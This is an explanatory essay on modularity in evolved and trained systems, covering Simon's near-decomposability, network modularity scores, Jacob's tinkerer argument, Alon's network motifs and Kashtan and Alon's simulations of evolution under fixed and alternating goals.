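# Are evolved and trained systems modular? Tinkering, kludges and modularity under varying goals

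## What a module is and how modularity is measured

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work largely on their own. Engineers design for it, so a mechanic can replace a car's battery without touching the brakes, and can test the battery alone when the car will not start. Living things and trained neural networks often work very well too, though nobody designed them part by part. Natural selection shaped the organisms, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent shaped the networks. Biologists and computer scientists have studied for decades how far these systems divide into parts with separate jobs, and what makes them do so.

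Whether evolved and trained systems are modular matters to anyone trying to explain how they work, because the usual method in both fields is to find the components, work out what each one does, and show how they combine. In a system without suitable components, that method will either fail or yield a neat but wrong account.

An artificial neural network consists of simple numerical units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training usually starts from random weights. A computer runs the network on examples, measures the error E, and calculates for every weight w how much E would change if w alone moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

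new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The rule updates all the weights at once, calculating each change as if the other weights stayed at their current values, and it makes no reference to parts of the network.

Natural selection is too slow to rerun at will, so researchers often simulate it with a genetic algorithm. The computer holds a population of candidate designs, such as the wiring plans of a few hundred small circuits. It scores each design on a task, copies the better ones, discards the worse ones, and makes random changes (mutations) to the copies. Many versions also mix pieces of two parent designs. The cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. A genetic algorithm needs only a score, so it works even when no derivative exists, as when a connection is either present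 or absent. The experimenter can also hold the task fixed or change it during a run. These simulations are limited in realism because the populations are small and the tasks are simple by biological standards.

### Modules, near-decomposability and kludges

A module is a group of elements that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the system. What happens inside a module therefore depends little on what happens outside it, a point *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* makes about genes and proteins. Jaeger and Monk (2021), in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, stress that every module still interacts with its surroundings and that modularity is always a matter of degree.

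Herbert Simon gave the classic account of this idea, which he called near-decomposability, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within each room even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

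The example can be written as a table of numbers r_ij, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The number is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no wall in common. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the table's diagonal, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small value ε. Simon concluded that in systems of this form, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once each room in the building has settled, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to track temperatures from then on.

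That large saving is why near-decomposability matters for explanation. *Evolutionary and Developmental Modules*, following Simon, describes systems at the other extreme as un-decomposable. Interactions between their components are as strong as those within them, so no such shortcut exists.

Simon thought that near-decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones but common in nature, and he offered a parable to explain why. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few minutes' work to an interruption. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000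 times as long per watch, though Simon warned against taking the number seriously. He concluded that hierarchies are the complex forms that have time to evolve. The parable explains how a system first forms from stable pieces, but not whether the pieces stay separate through millions of years of later modification. It also fits gradient descent poorly, because a network has all its units from the start of training and is never partly assembled.

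A weak connection does not always mean a weak influence. It does in the building, where heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference, so a well-insulated wall always keeps the effect small. However, *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that in non-linear systems small differences can grow into large ones, which casts doubt on whether an observer can disentangle the subsystems at all. For example, a weak signal through a weak connection can flip a switch. Genes and artificial neurons both respond non-linearly, so researchers have to show near-decomposability in them by experiment and cannot infer it from the strength of the connections alone.

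In 1962 Jackson Granholm defined a kludge as "an ill-assorted collection of poorly matching parts, forming a distressing whole", a definition that *Disassembling the Mind?* (2010) quotes in reviewing a book by the psychologist Gary Marcus. According to Liddle and Shackelford's *The Human Mind Isn't Perfect*, Marcus's own definition adds that the clumsy solution is surprisingly effective. A kludge is a workable solution patched together from ill-fitting parts, which a designer starting afresh would not choose. The biologist François Jacob described evolution as a tinkerer, so we might expect it to produce kludges. But a kludge can still be modular. A radio repaired with pieces from three other radios may have distinct parts that fit badly. A kludge becomes hard to explain only when the patches make one part do some of another's work, as when a radio's power supply also does some of the tuning.

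### Scoring the wiring

Structural modularity is division into modules judged from the wiring alone. To measure it, researchers treat the system as a network of nodes (neurons, genes, logic gates) and links. The standard score comes from the physicists Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Given some division of the nodes into groups, it measures how many more links fall inside the groups than chance would put there. In the notation of Fortunato (2007), in *Quality functions in community detection*, the score is

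Q = Σ_s [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

The sum runs over all the groups s. L is the number of links in the whole network, and l_s is the number of links with both ends inside group s, so l_s/L is the fraction of all links that are inside that group. d_s is the group's total degree, which is the sum of the number of links at each of its nodes, so a link inside the group counts twice. The L links have 2L ends, and d_s of these belong to the group. If one shuffled the links at random but kept the number at each node the same, the chance that any given link had both ends in the group would be about (d_s/2L)². The formula subtracts this expected fraction from the real one.

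Take two triangles joined by a single link. There are seven links, so L = 7. Each triangle has three internal links, so l_s = 3. Two of its nodes have two links and one has three, so d_s = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 3/7 − 1/4, and

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

A worse division has a lower Q. Moving one of the two bridging nodes into the other group lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes into a single group gives exactly zero. The modularity of a network is the highest Q that any of its divisions achieves. Finding that maximum is computationally intractable for large networks, so researchers use approximate searches.

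Newman and Girvan reported that networks with real communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Their best-known example is a network of friendships in a university karate club that later split after a dispute. It scored about 0.4 when divided in two, and the division matched the actual split almost perfectly. Figures like these have encouraged people to treat any network that scores above about 0.3 as modular, though there are good reasons not to.

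Larger networks can reach a higher Q because they can contain more groups. With g groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g, so a network that splits perfectly into two halves scores at most 0.5. Fortunato gives the example of a ring of cliques, which are groups in which every node is linked to every other. If each clique has five nodes and a single link to the next clique, his formula gives a Q of 0.58 for a ring of three cliques, 0.81 for ten and 0.88 for thirty, although the cliques are equally distinct in all three rings. In the ring of thirty, treating neighbouring pairs of cliques as single modules raises Q slightly, from 0.876 to 0.888, so a search for the highest Q will merge cliques that are really separate modules. Network scientists call this the resolution limit.

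Sparse networks can also score high without having modules in any useful sense, as *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) shows for trees and treelike networks. A chain of sixteen nodes, cut into four stretches of four, has a Q of about 0.55, well above that of the two triangles, although the stretches differ only in whether they lie at an end. Random networks can score high too, because a search through enough divisions will usually find one with a high Q by chance.

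Researchers comparing networks of different sizes therefore often use a normalised score:

Qm = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_real is the network's score. Q_rand is the average score of random networks with the same numbers of nodes and links, and usually the same number of links at each node. Q_max is the highest score possible under those constraints. A Qm of 0 means the network is no more modular than chance, and a Qm of 1 means it is as modular as possible. This correction can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose network A has a Q of 0.55, with a random average of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.80, and network B has a Q of 0.40, with a random average of 0.20 and a maximum of 0.60. A has the higher Q, but its Qm is about 0.17, while B's is 0.5.

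In many trained neural networks, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so counting links cannot show how the units are grouped, even after normalising. Researchers have to weight each link by its strength or delete the weak links first, and the measured modularity depends partly on how they do this.

### When wiring and function come apart

Functional modularity is division into parts that each do an identifiable job, judged by what happens when someone changes them. Two lines of work show that a system's wiring need not reveal it, since functional modularity and modular wiring can each occur without the other.

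*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) shows that a network can have modular wiring while its modules specialise only weakly. The study used small neural networks made of two densely connected halves, and varied the number of connections between the halves. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The natural division of labour is for each half to recognise its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. After training the networks by gradient descent, Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by testing how well each digit could be decoded from each half, removing a half and measuring the damage, and checking whether a half's activity changed when only the other half's digit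 changed. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4 (the maximum for two halves is 0.5).

An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used halves of 100 neurons and somewhat different measures. Two of its three measures began to rise only once Q passed 0.49, which meant keeping fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves. One per cent still leaves about 100 connections in each direction, far more than it takes to carry one bit, which may be why the halves kept sharing their work. The threshold would surely differ outside these toy networks, but the results show that a high Q does not guarantee separate functions.

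A fruit fly embryo supplies the reverse case. Four "gap genes" help to lay out the body from head to tail, and they regulate each other so densely that no clusters stand out in the wiring. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, took a computer model fitted to measurements of these genes and deleted one gene at a time, checking at each position along the embryo whether the behaviour changed. In each of three successive regions, one of the four genes turned out to be dispensable, and it was a different gene each time. The network therefore contains three overlapping subcircuits of three genes each. They all have the same wiring pattern but differ in the strengths of their interactions, and they behave differently: towards the front of the embryo the boundaries between gene domains stay put, and further back they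 drift forwards. The functions are separable although the wiring is not. (The deletions took place in the model, not in flies, but earlier work had tested the model extensively against data.)

But low structural modularity does not show whether a circuit's functions are separable. In *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017) searched by computer through two-gene circuits that can produce either of two quite different patterns across a row of cells, with both genes necessary for both patterns. Some, which they call hybrid, are two simpler circuits laid on top of each other. Others, which they call emergent, do not fully break down into simpler circuits, and these were just as robust as the hybrids.

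Biologists also use other notions of a module, which sometimes conflict. Jaeger and Monk describe variational modules, which are traits that vary independently across individuals or species, as eyes and ears can. Winther (2001), in *Varieties of Modules*, separates structural, developmental and physiological modules and gives an example where they conflict. The heart and the eye are distinct structures in an adult vertebrate, but the embryonic tissue that gives rise to the heart also helps trigger the formation of the eye, so the two are less distinct during development. Zelditch and Goswami (2021), in *What does modularity mean?*, find that modularity metrics measure different properties and that methods for identifying modules use sometimes conflicting criteria. An experiment's finding that one kind of modularity rose or fell therefore may not apply to the others.

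### What a component-wise explanation needs

A component-wise explanation describes what each part of a system does and how the parts combine. It requires identifiable parts, roles that hold across contexts, and interactions few or weak enough to list.

The parts need not be physically separate. The fly's subcircuits share genes, and a part of a neural network might be a pattern of activity spread over many neurons. But there must be a principled way to say where one part ends and the next begins, and the boundaries should not move whenever the investigator changes method.

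Stable roles are harder to establish. Jaeger and Monk note that adding or removing a single connection in a small gene circuit can completely change what the circuit can do, so a part studied in isolation may behave differently in place. The standard test is to fix a component's output (clamping) or remove the component (ablation) and see what changes, but the results can mislead. In the fly model, deleting the gene *hunchback* has a negligible effect in one region and a significant one in another, so someone who looked only at the first would wrongly call the gene useless. Duplicate parts can also hide a component's role, since removing either one may do no visible harm. Béna and Goodman (2025) cite evidence that single-lesion experiments can be insufficient to establish causes, or even biased.

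The limit on interactions matters partly because of the number of combinations to study. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, which a researcher could study one by one. But if the effect of each part depends on the state of all the others together, there are more than a million combinations. In that case, even a complete list of parts and their roles doesn't explain the behaviour, because it leaves out how the parts produce it together. Jaeger and Monk argue that experiments that break one component at a time rarely show this outside the simplest cases. In a nearly decomposable system, most combinations hardly matter, so an investigator can leave them out with only a small error.

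## The argument that evolution works like a tinkerer

The best-known argument for expecting evolved systems to be untidy comes from *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977) by François Jacob, a French biologist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1965 for work on how cells control their genes. Jacob objected to the common comparison between natural selection and an engineer. An engineer works to a plan and foresees the product, has materials and machines made specifically for the task, and, if good, comes close to the best product that the technology of the time allows. Natural selection has no plan and can only alter organisms that already exist, and its results are often far from perfect. As examples of imperfection, Jacob quoted a list from Darwin that includes bees that die from using their own sting, and drones that hives produce in vast numbers for a single act and then slaughter.

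Jacob preferred to compare natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes workable objects out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard. He credited the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, whose book *The Savage Mind* (1962) contrasts the engineer with the *bricoleur*, or handyman. The mailing-list post *Evolution as tinkerer, not engineer* quotes Lévi-Strauss's description of the bricoleur as "adept at performing a large number of diverse tasks". Jacob took from him the idea that nothing in the tinkerer's stock has a fixed purpose, and that the tinkerer keeps each item because it might be useful. An old bicycle wheel becomes a roulette wheel, and a broken chair becomes the cabinet of a radio. Jacob wrote that evolution similarly makes a wing from a leg, or part of an ear from a piece of jaw.

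Calcott, Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering and Biology*, point out that Jacob's argument mixes claims about a process with a claim about its products. The lack of a plan and of purpose-made materials are facts about how evolution proceeds. Imperfection is a property of the organisms that result, and Jacob inferred it from the process. None of his three contrasts is about modularity, and they do not imply that organisms are modular or that they are not, because a patched-up radio can still have distinct parts and a highly refined machine can have parts that do several jobs. In many airliners, for example, the sealed structure of the wing also serves as the fuel tank, which saves weight.

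### What Jacob's examples show about parts

If evolution works like a tinkerer, a design should depend on its history, and Jacob's main evidence for this is the eye. Eyes have evolved many times, on at least three different principles, and the lens eyes of octopuses and vertebrates work in almost the same way. But the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in molluscs and away from it in vertebrates. In vertebrates the nerve fibres therefore run across the front of the retina and have to pass through it to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer starting afresh would probably not choose this layout, but it does not make the eye hard to explain, because the lens still focuses the light and the retina still detects it.

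Reuse also requires parts to be somewhat independent of their surroundings, which Jacob did not discuss. A tinkerer can turn a chair into a radio cabinet only because the wood stays rigid after it leaves the chair. A part whose behaviour depended on everything around it would be useless anywhere else. Even altering a part in place requires some independence, since a leg can become a wing only if the changes leave the heart and gut working. Frequent reuse is therefore some evidence that organisms have separable parts.

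Gene duplication fits this reasoning best. Jacob thought the chance of a working protein arising from a random string of amino acids was practically zero, so new proteins had to come from old ones. In the mechanism he described, duplication gives the organism two copies of a gene. One copy keeps doing the original job, so mutations can build up in the other more or less freely. Occasionally the altered copy does something useful, and selection then improves it. Jacob's evidence was that proteins with different functions often share long stretches of sequence. Biologists have since found genes that arose from DNA that did not code for protein, but duplication remains a major source of new genes.

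Later discoveries strengthened the case for reusable parts. The encyclopedia article *"Evolution and Tinkering" (1977), by Francois Jacob* reports that many biologists at first found Jacob's thesis blatantly obvious. In 1983 Walter Gehring's team in Basel discovered the homeobox, a standard stretch of DNA in genes that control body plan development. Researchers soon found it in animals from flies to humans, and biologists then began to cite Jacob's idea explicitly. The online essay *Evolution of Modularity* adds more direct evidence. Protein subunits can still function after they are fused, and receptor circuits can still function after they are swapped. The essay also gives an exception, the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins.

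However, Jacob also described how duplication can tie parts together. A change in one protein can disturb the proteins it interacts with, and selection may then favour compensating changes in them. After many rounds of this, each protein may work well only with its own partners, so a part that was separable when it was duplicated may not stay separable.

The lung shows the opposite order of events. In Jacob's account, which he took from the biologist Ernst Mayr, certain freshwater fish living in stagnant pools with too little oxygen began to swallow air and absorb oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured fish with pouches in the oesophagus, and the pouches gradually enlarged into lungs. A biologist examining an early fish would have found one organ that both carried food and took in oxygen. In a mammal, the two jobs belong to largely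 separate organs, with a small and well-understood conflict between them. Food and air still share part of the throat in humans, so people can choke.

Of Jacob's examples, protein cascades in the blood are the hardest to explain one component at a time. Clotting, inflammation and the complement system (a defence against infection) each involve about ten proteins, which are inactive at first. When something activates the first protein, it cuts the second at a specific point, a fragment of the second cuts the third, and so on. The leftover fragments activate or inhibit other steps. A fragment from one cascade can also act in another cascade or in a different process altogether. Jacob concluded that biologists generally cannot predict what such molecules will be or how they relate to the rest of the body, and can only detect, purify and analyse them.

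This is evidence of entanglement, although its extent is unclear. Jacob wrote that the three chains are "not wholly independent", and he noted that researchers had analysed each separately in some detail. They could do so only because most steps in a cascade belong to that cascade. But an enzyme can cut many copies of its target, so a cascade can amplify a small signal. A few molecules that cross between cascades might therefore have a large effect, and counting the links would not show how separate the cascades are.

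### Kludges in the mind

Jacob's last example is the human brain. Following the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, he described an old set of structures that controls emotion and bodily functions, and a newer one, the neocortex, that controls thought. In his account, evolution added the new structures to the old without fully coordinating them. He compared this to adding a jet engine to an old horse cart, and thought it unsurprising that accidents and conflicts follow.

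This comparison relies on MacLean's picture of new brain layers on top of old ones, which later comparative work has largely discredited. Vertebrates share the same basic divisions of the brain, and evolution has modified the old divisions along with the new. Even if the picture were right, it would not support the idea that brains lack modules. A jet engine on a horse cart is a bad design, but its two parts are still easy to tell apart. Jacob's claim that the old centres keep strong connections to other systems, and escape full control by the neocortex, would matter more, because it concerns how strongly the parts interact.

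Gary Marcus made a fuller case for the mind as a kludge in his book *Kluge* (2008), with memory as one of his main examples. A computer stores each item at a known address and can fetch exactly that item. People retrieve memories through cues and context, so similar memories interfere with each other, and a driver who uses the same car park every day may walk to yesterday's space. Marcus argues that evolution could not start again, so it built human reasoning on top of a memory system that had served other animals well enough. This plausibly explains why memory is unreliable, but an unreliable memory can still be a distinct component with a describable job. Showing that the mind can't be explained by its parts would require evidence that memory and other faculties share too much machinery to be described separately.

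### Simon's arithmetic and its weak premise

Jacob's argument leaves open whether a blind process would tend to produce separate parts. Simon's parable of the two watchmakers gives a reason to think that it would. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts without interruption, while Hora builds subassemblies of ten. If the chance of an interruption is p = 0.01 for each part, the chances of finishing an assembly are

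Tempus: 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004
Hora: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly that he completes. Simon also estimated that an interruption costs Tempus 20 times as much work, about 100 parts against five. In Hora's favour these two ratios multiply, but Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself). Simon's estimate is then

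(1/111) × 20 × 20,000 ≈ 3,600

which he rounded to 4,000. An exact calculation gives about half of this. The expected number of parts that a watchmaker must add to get n in a row without interruption is ((1 − p)^−n − 1)/p. That comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and about 1,170 for Hora's, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon's shortcut treated all of Hora's attempts as if they cost five parts, although nine in ten succeed and use all ten.

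The factor of two makes little difference, but the result depends heavily on p, the chance of an interruption. If p is one in a thousand, the same formula implies that Tempus has to do only about one and a half times as much work as Hora. Nobody knows what value of p fits the evolution of a cell or an organ. Simon thought that his admittedly unrealistic assumptions understated the advantage of building in stages.

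He gave a second illustration in which the reduction in effort is even larger. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. Simon was unsure which example was the better model of evolution. The watchmaker needs partial products that hold together, while the burglar needs separate feedback on each part. The burglar would get no such feedback if the right setting of each dial depended on all the others.

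Both examples have a weak point, because they assume that the helpful intermediate stages exist. Simon's conclusion was conditional. He said that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms are available and how they are distributed. He had in mind pieces that drift together in a small volume and stay together if the combination is stable. In an established lineage, however, each intermediate stage must be an organism that survives and reproduces. Hora can leave a subassembly on his bench until he needs it, but selection does not preserve half of a clotting system unless it already does something useful.

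Jacob's example of the lung shows that intermediate stages can be useful without being separate components. Every fish in the sequence was a complete animal with a working oesophagus, and each slight enlargement helped it breathe. Evolution reached the lung through stable stages, as Simon's argument requires, but it did not assemble the lung from finished pieces. Simon's parable fits some other cases better, such as mitochondria, which supply energy in complex cells. Their ancestors lived as independent bacteria before they came to live inside other cells. Simon's argument therefore supports gradual construction more strongly than modularity.

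### Alon's reply to Jacob

In 2003 the systems biologist Uri Alon answered Jacob with *Biological Networks: The Tinkerer as an Engineer*, published in *Science*, where Jacob's essay had also appeared. Alon accepted that evolution tinkers, but argued that the networks of genes and proteins it produces share three features with good engineering. They are modular, they are robust (they keep working when the properties of their components vary), and they repeatedly use the same small circuit elements.

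These recurring elements are called network motifs, and Alon, in *Network motifs*, reviews the theory and experiments on them in gene networks. One is the feedforward loop, in which gene X activates gene Y, and X and Y both regulate gene Z. In one common version, Z switches on only when both X and Y are active. Suppose that a signal activates X, and that the cell then produces the protein of gene Y at rate β and loses a fraction α of it per unit of time, through breakdown and through dilution as the cell grows. The amount of this protein after time t is

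Y(t) = (β/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

The amount of Y levels off at β/α and reaches half that level after a time of ln 2/α, which Alon calls the response time. If Z needs half the final amount of Y, the loop filters out any signal shorter than the response time, so the signal has no effect on Z. For a protein that the cell loses only through growth, the response time is one cell generation.

Motifs like this are encouraging for attempts to explain a system component by component, since an investigator can work out what an element can do and then look for it elsewhere. In a passage from his textbook quoted in the online essay *Book Review*, Alon claims that random tinkering "converges again and again onto a defined set of circuit elements". The reviewer had doubted that humans could understand organisms at all, and names the book as a major reason for changing their mind.

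The evidence is stronger for reuse than for modularity. A motif is a pattern of links, and its genes may have many other links to the rest of the network, so finding many motifs does not show that any of them is isolated. The same pattern can also produce different behaviour, as the fruit fly's three gap-gene subcircuits show. Calcott and colleagues also think it is premature to conclude that motifs are common because they are useful, since other researchers have shown that motifs may arise without selection for their function. That objection is about how motifs arise, and a feedforward loop can filter signals whatever its origin.

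Calcott and colleagues object more broadly to the contrast between tinkerers and engineers, because real engineers tinker. In the 1970s and 1980s, many large software projects followed a fixed sequence of analysis, design, programming and testing. By some estimates more than half of large projects failed, and critics often blamed the rigid sequence. Programmers now mostly work in repeated cycles, modifying existing software as the goals change. The result is often what the computer scientists Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder call a "Big Ball of Mud", a sprawling program with no clear structure that stays in use because it works. So a resemblance between evolved and engineered networks would not show that the evolved ones are modular.

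Software engineers value modularity because it makes later changes easier, and they sometimes reorganise a working program for that reason alone, without changing what it does. Evolution may be able to do something similar. Calcott and colleagues describe work by Karthik Raman and Andreas Wagner on programmable digital circuits, in which a series of small changes can turn one circuit into a differently built one that computes exactly the same function. A lineage could in principle move from a non-modular design to a modular one in this way without losing performance. But it could just as easily move back, because natural selection favours organisms that do well now, whether or not their design would make later changes easier. Alon's comparison therefore needs another reason for selection to favour modules. One candidate is an environment that keeps changing, so that lineages with separable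 parts repeatedly adapt faster than their rivals. Alon and his colleague Nadav Kashtan later tested this idea in simulated evolution.

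## Simulated evolution under fixed and changing goals

Neural networks, electronic hardware and software produced by simulated evolution often worked but seldom divided into understandable parts, whereas biologists see modules at every scale from proteins to limbs. Kashtan and Alon suspected that this was because the simulations, unlike nature, kept the goal fixed. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), they compared evolution under a fixed goal with evolution under "modularly varying goals", which change over time but always combine the same subproblems.

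### Circuits of NAND gates

In the main experiment, small logic circuits evolved. Each circuit had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, each either 0 or 1, and one output. The only building block was the NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic function. The fixed goal was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the circuit had to output 1 only if X differed from Y and Z also differed from W. Four inputs have 16 possible combinations, and a circuit's score was the fraction that it got right. In the other condition, the goal alternated every 20 generations between the one above and

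(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

The two goals need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them.

| | Fixed goal | Alternating goals |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a perfect circuit | 36 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Generations needed | about 9,000 | about 1,400 |
| Modularity (Qm) | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Usual size of the circuit | 10 gates | 11 gates |

Circuits evolved under the fixed goal were barely more modular than expected by chance. Those evolved under alternating goals typically had three modules, two that computed the XORs and a third that combined the results. Each time the goal changed, most of the population had the wrong circuit, but a perfect one reappeared after about five generations.

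### Why a modular circuit switches cheaply

One can build such a circuit by hand. Four NAND gates compute X XOR Y:

p = NAND(X, Y)
q = NAND(X, p)
r = NAND(Y, p)
a = NAND(q, r)

If X is 1 and Y is 0, then p is 1, q is 0, r is 1 and a is 1, as it should be. If X and Y are both 1, then p is 0, so q and r are both 1 and a is 0. Four more gates compute b = Z XOR W in the same way. Three gates then combine a and b into an OR:

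a OR b = NAND( NAND(a, a), NAND(b, b) )

NAND(a, a) is the opposite of a, so the last gate outputs 0 only when a and b are both 0. The whole circuit has 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 gates.

Suppose that the goal now changes to the AND version. Two rewired connections are enough. One input of the first combining gate moves from a to b, and one input of the second moves from b to a:

NAND( NAND(a, b), NAND(b, a) ) = a AND b

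The other 20 of the circuit's 22 gate inputs stay the same. Each of the two changes raises the score, so selection can favour each one as it arises, and they don't have to happen together. Just after the switch, the OR circuit is wrong whenever exactly one of a and b is 1, which happens for 8 of the 16 input combinations. After either change alone, the circuit outputs just a or just b, which is right for 12 of the 16. The second change makes it right for all 16. This makes a recovery in about five generations easy to understand. A circuit whose gates each contribute to both XORs and to the final step may have no such short route.

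Modular circuits therefore gain an advantage every time the goal switches, because the circuits that recover first leave the most descendants. After dozens of switches, the population descends from circuits that repeatedly recovered quickly.

The modular circuits usually had one extra gate, but the gate counts do not fully explain why the fixed goal produced tangled circuits. An AND needs only two NAND gates, so a modular circuit could have met the fixed goal with 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 gates, no more than the circuits that evolved. The number of alternatives probably matters more. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, note that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually better. Even when a simulation starts from a modular design, so many possible mutations connect one module to another that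 some such mutation nearly always raises fitness.

### The retina task and the controls

Kashtan and Alon repeated the comparison with small neural networks. Each network received an image of eight black or white pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side counted as objects. One goal was to report whether both sides contained an object, and the other was to report whether at least one side did. Networks evolved under the fixed goal had an average Qm of 0.15, and those evolved under alternating goals had an average of 0.35. This difference is smaller than the one for logic circuits, and Qm measures only the wiring. The circuits are better evidence for functional modularity, because one can identify the gates that compute each XOR.

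The systems that evolved under alternating goals also contained network motifs like those in gene networks, although the scoring did not reward motifs.

Two controls narrow down the cause. In the first, the goal alternated between random functions that shared no subproblems. No modularity evolved, so a changing goal is not enough on its own to produce it. In the second, Kashtan and Alon took circuits that had become modular and kept the goal fixed. When the scoring also rewarded small size, the circuits lost their modularity within tens of generations. On this account, selection has to keep restoring modularity, so an organism would not remain modular just because its distant ancestors lived in a changeable world.

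In a follow-up, *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) tested whether what populations evolved under changing goals would also help them with new ones. Logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules evolved under goals that repeatedly recombined the same subgoals, and the populations then adapted rapidly to new combinations. This is expected if each module did an identifiable job that was useful in more than one setting. It is harder to explain if the populations had only settled close to two particular solutions.

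### The effect on speed

Alternating goals might seem bound to slow evolution down, since the population repeatedly has to abandon what it has just achieved. In the circuit experiment it reached a perfect solution about six times as fast. Kashtan, Noor and Alon, in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), studied this effect across several kinds of system and a range of goals. They measured T_FG, the number of generations that a random starting population needs to solve a goal that never changes, and T_MVG, the number it needs to solve the same goal when it alternates with related ones. The speedup is the ratio of the two:

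S = T_FG / T_MVG

For logic circuits, the speedup S was larger for harder goals, growing roughly as T_FG^0.7, where T_FG is the time needed under a fixed goal. If one goal takes ten times as long as another under fixed conditions, its speedup is therefore about five times as large (10^0.7 ≈ 5), and it takes only about twice as long under alternating goals.

The proposed explanation is that changing goals can free populations that have stalled. Under a fixed goal, a population often ends up on a plateau, where no available mutation makes much difference, or on a minor peak, where every available mutation makes things worse. The same design usually scores differently under a related goal, so mutations that were useless become useful and the population moves on. When the first goal returns, the population may be better placed to evolve toward it. Unrelated goals can also dislodge a population,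 and in some of the simulations they sped up evolution slightly, but they push it in no particular direction.

### A model that can be solved exactly

Simulations like these show what happens without showing exactly why, so Kashtan and colleagues looked for the simplest system that behaves in a similar way. In their 2009 model, an organism is nothing more than a square table of numbers, the matrix A, that turns a list of N inputs v into a list of N outputs:

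output = A v

The inputs might be the amounts of different nutrients, and the outputs the activity of the genes that process them. The entry a_ij is the effect of input j on output i. A matrix is modular if its non-zero entries form square blocks along the diagonal, as the large numbers do in Simon's table of heat flows, with zeros everywhere else. A goal specifies the outputs u that the organism should produce for certain inputs. Fitness is

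F = F₀ − |A v − u|² − ε Σ a_ij²

F₀ is the greatest possible benefit. The second term penalises wrong outputs. The third penalises the size of the entries, to reflect the material a cell uses to make proteins, and ε is small because giving the right output matters much more than saving material.

Let N be 2, and let goal 1 be to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). The first output is a₁₁ + a₁₂, so any two numbers that add up to 1 will work. The modular choice is (1, 0), whose squares add up to 1. The choice (½, ½) uses both inputs, and its squares add up to only ½. The second row of the matrix works the same way, so the total penalty is 2ε for the modular matrix and ε for the mixed one, and the best design under this goal alone is not modular.

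Goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). Now a₁₁ − a₁₂ has to equal 1, and the cheapest choice is (½, −½), which is not modular either. But only one pair of numbers satisfies both goals:

a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1, so a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0

This is the modular design. Each goal allows infinitely many solutions, and the two together allow one.

The speed of evolution in the model depends on how the entries change. Kashtan and colleagues assumed that each entry moves uphill at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness function, which is gradient descent with fitness turned upside down to serve as the error. (They report similar results with genetic algorithms.) The motion is easiest to follow through the sum s = a₁₁ + a₁₂ and the difference d = a₁₁ − a₁₂. While goal 1 applies,

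ds/dt = −4(s − 1) − 2εs
dd/dt = −2εd

The sum therefore quickly approaches a value very close to 1, while the difference slowly shrinks towards 0. If ε is 0.01, the sum settles on a timescale of about 0.25 time units and the difference on a timescale of about 50. Under a fixed goal, the organism soon gives the right output, then slowly drifts towards the less penalised, non-modular design.

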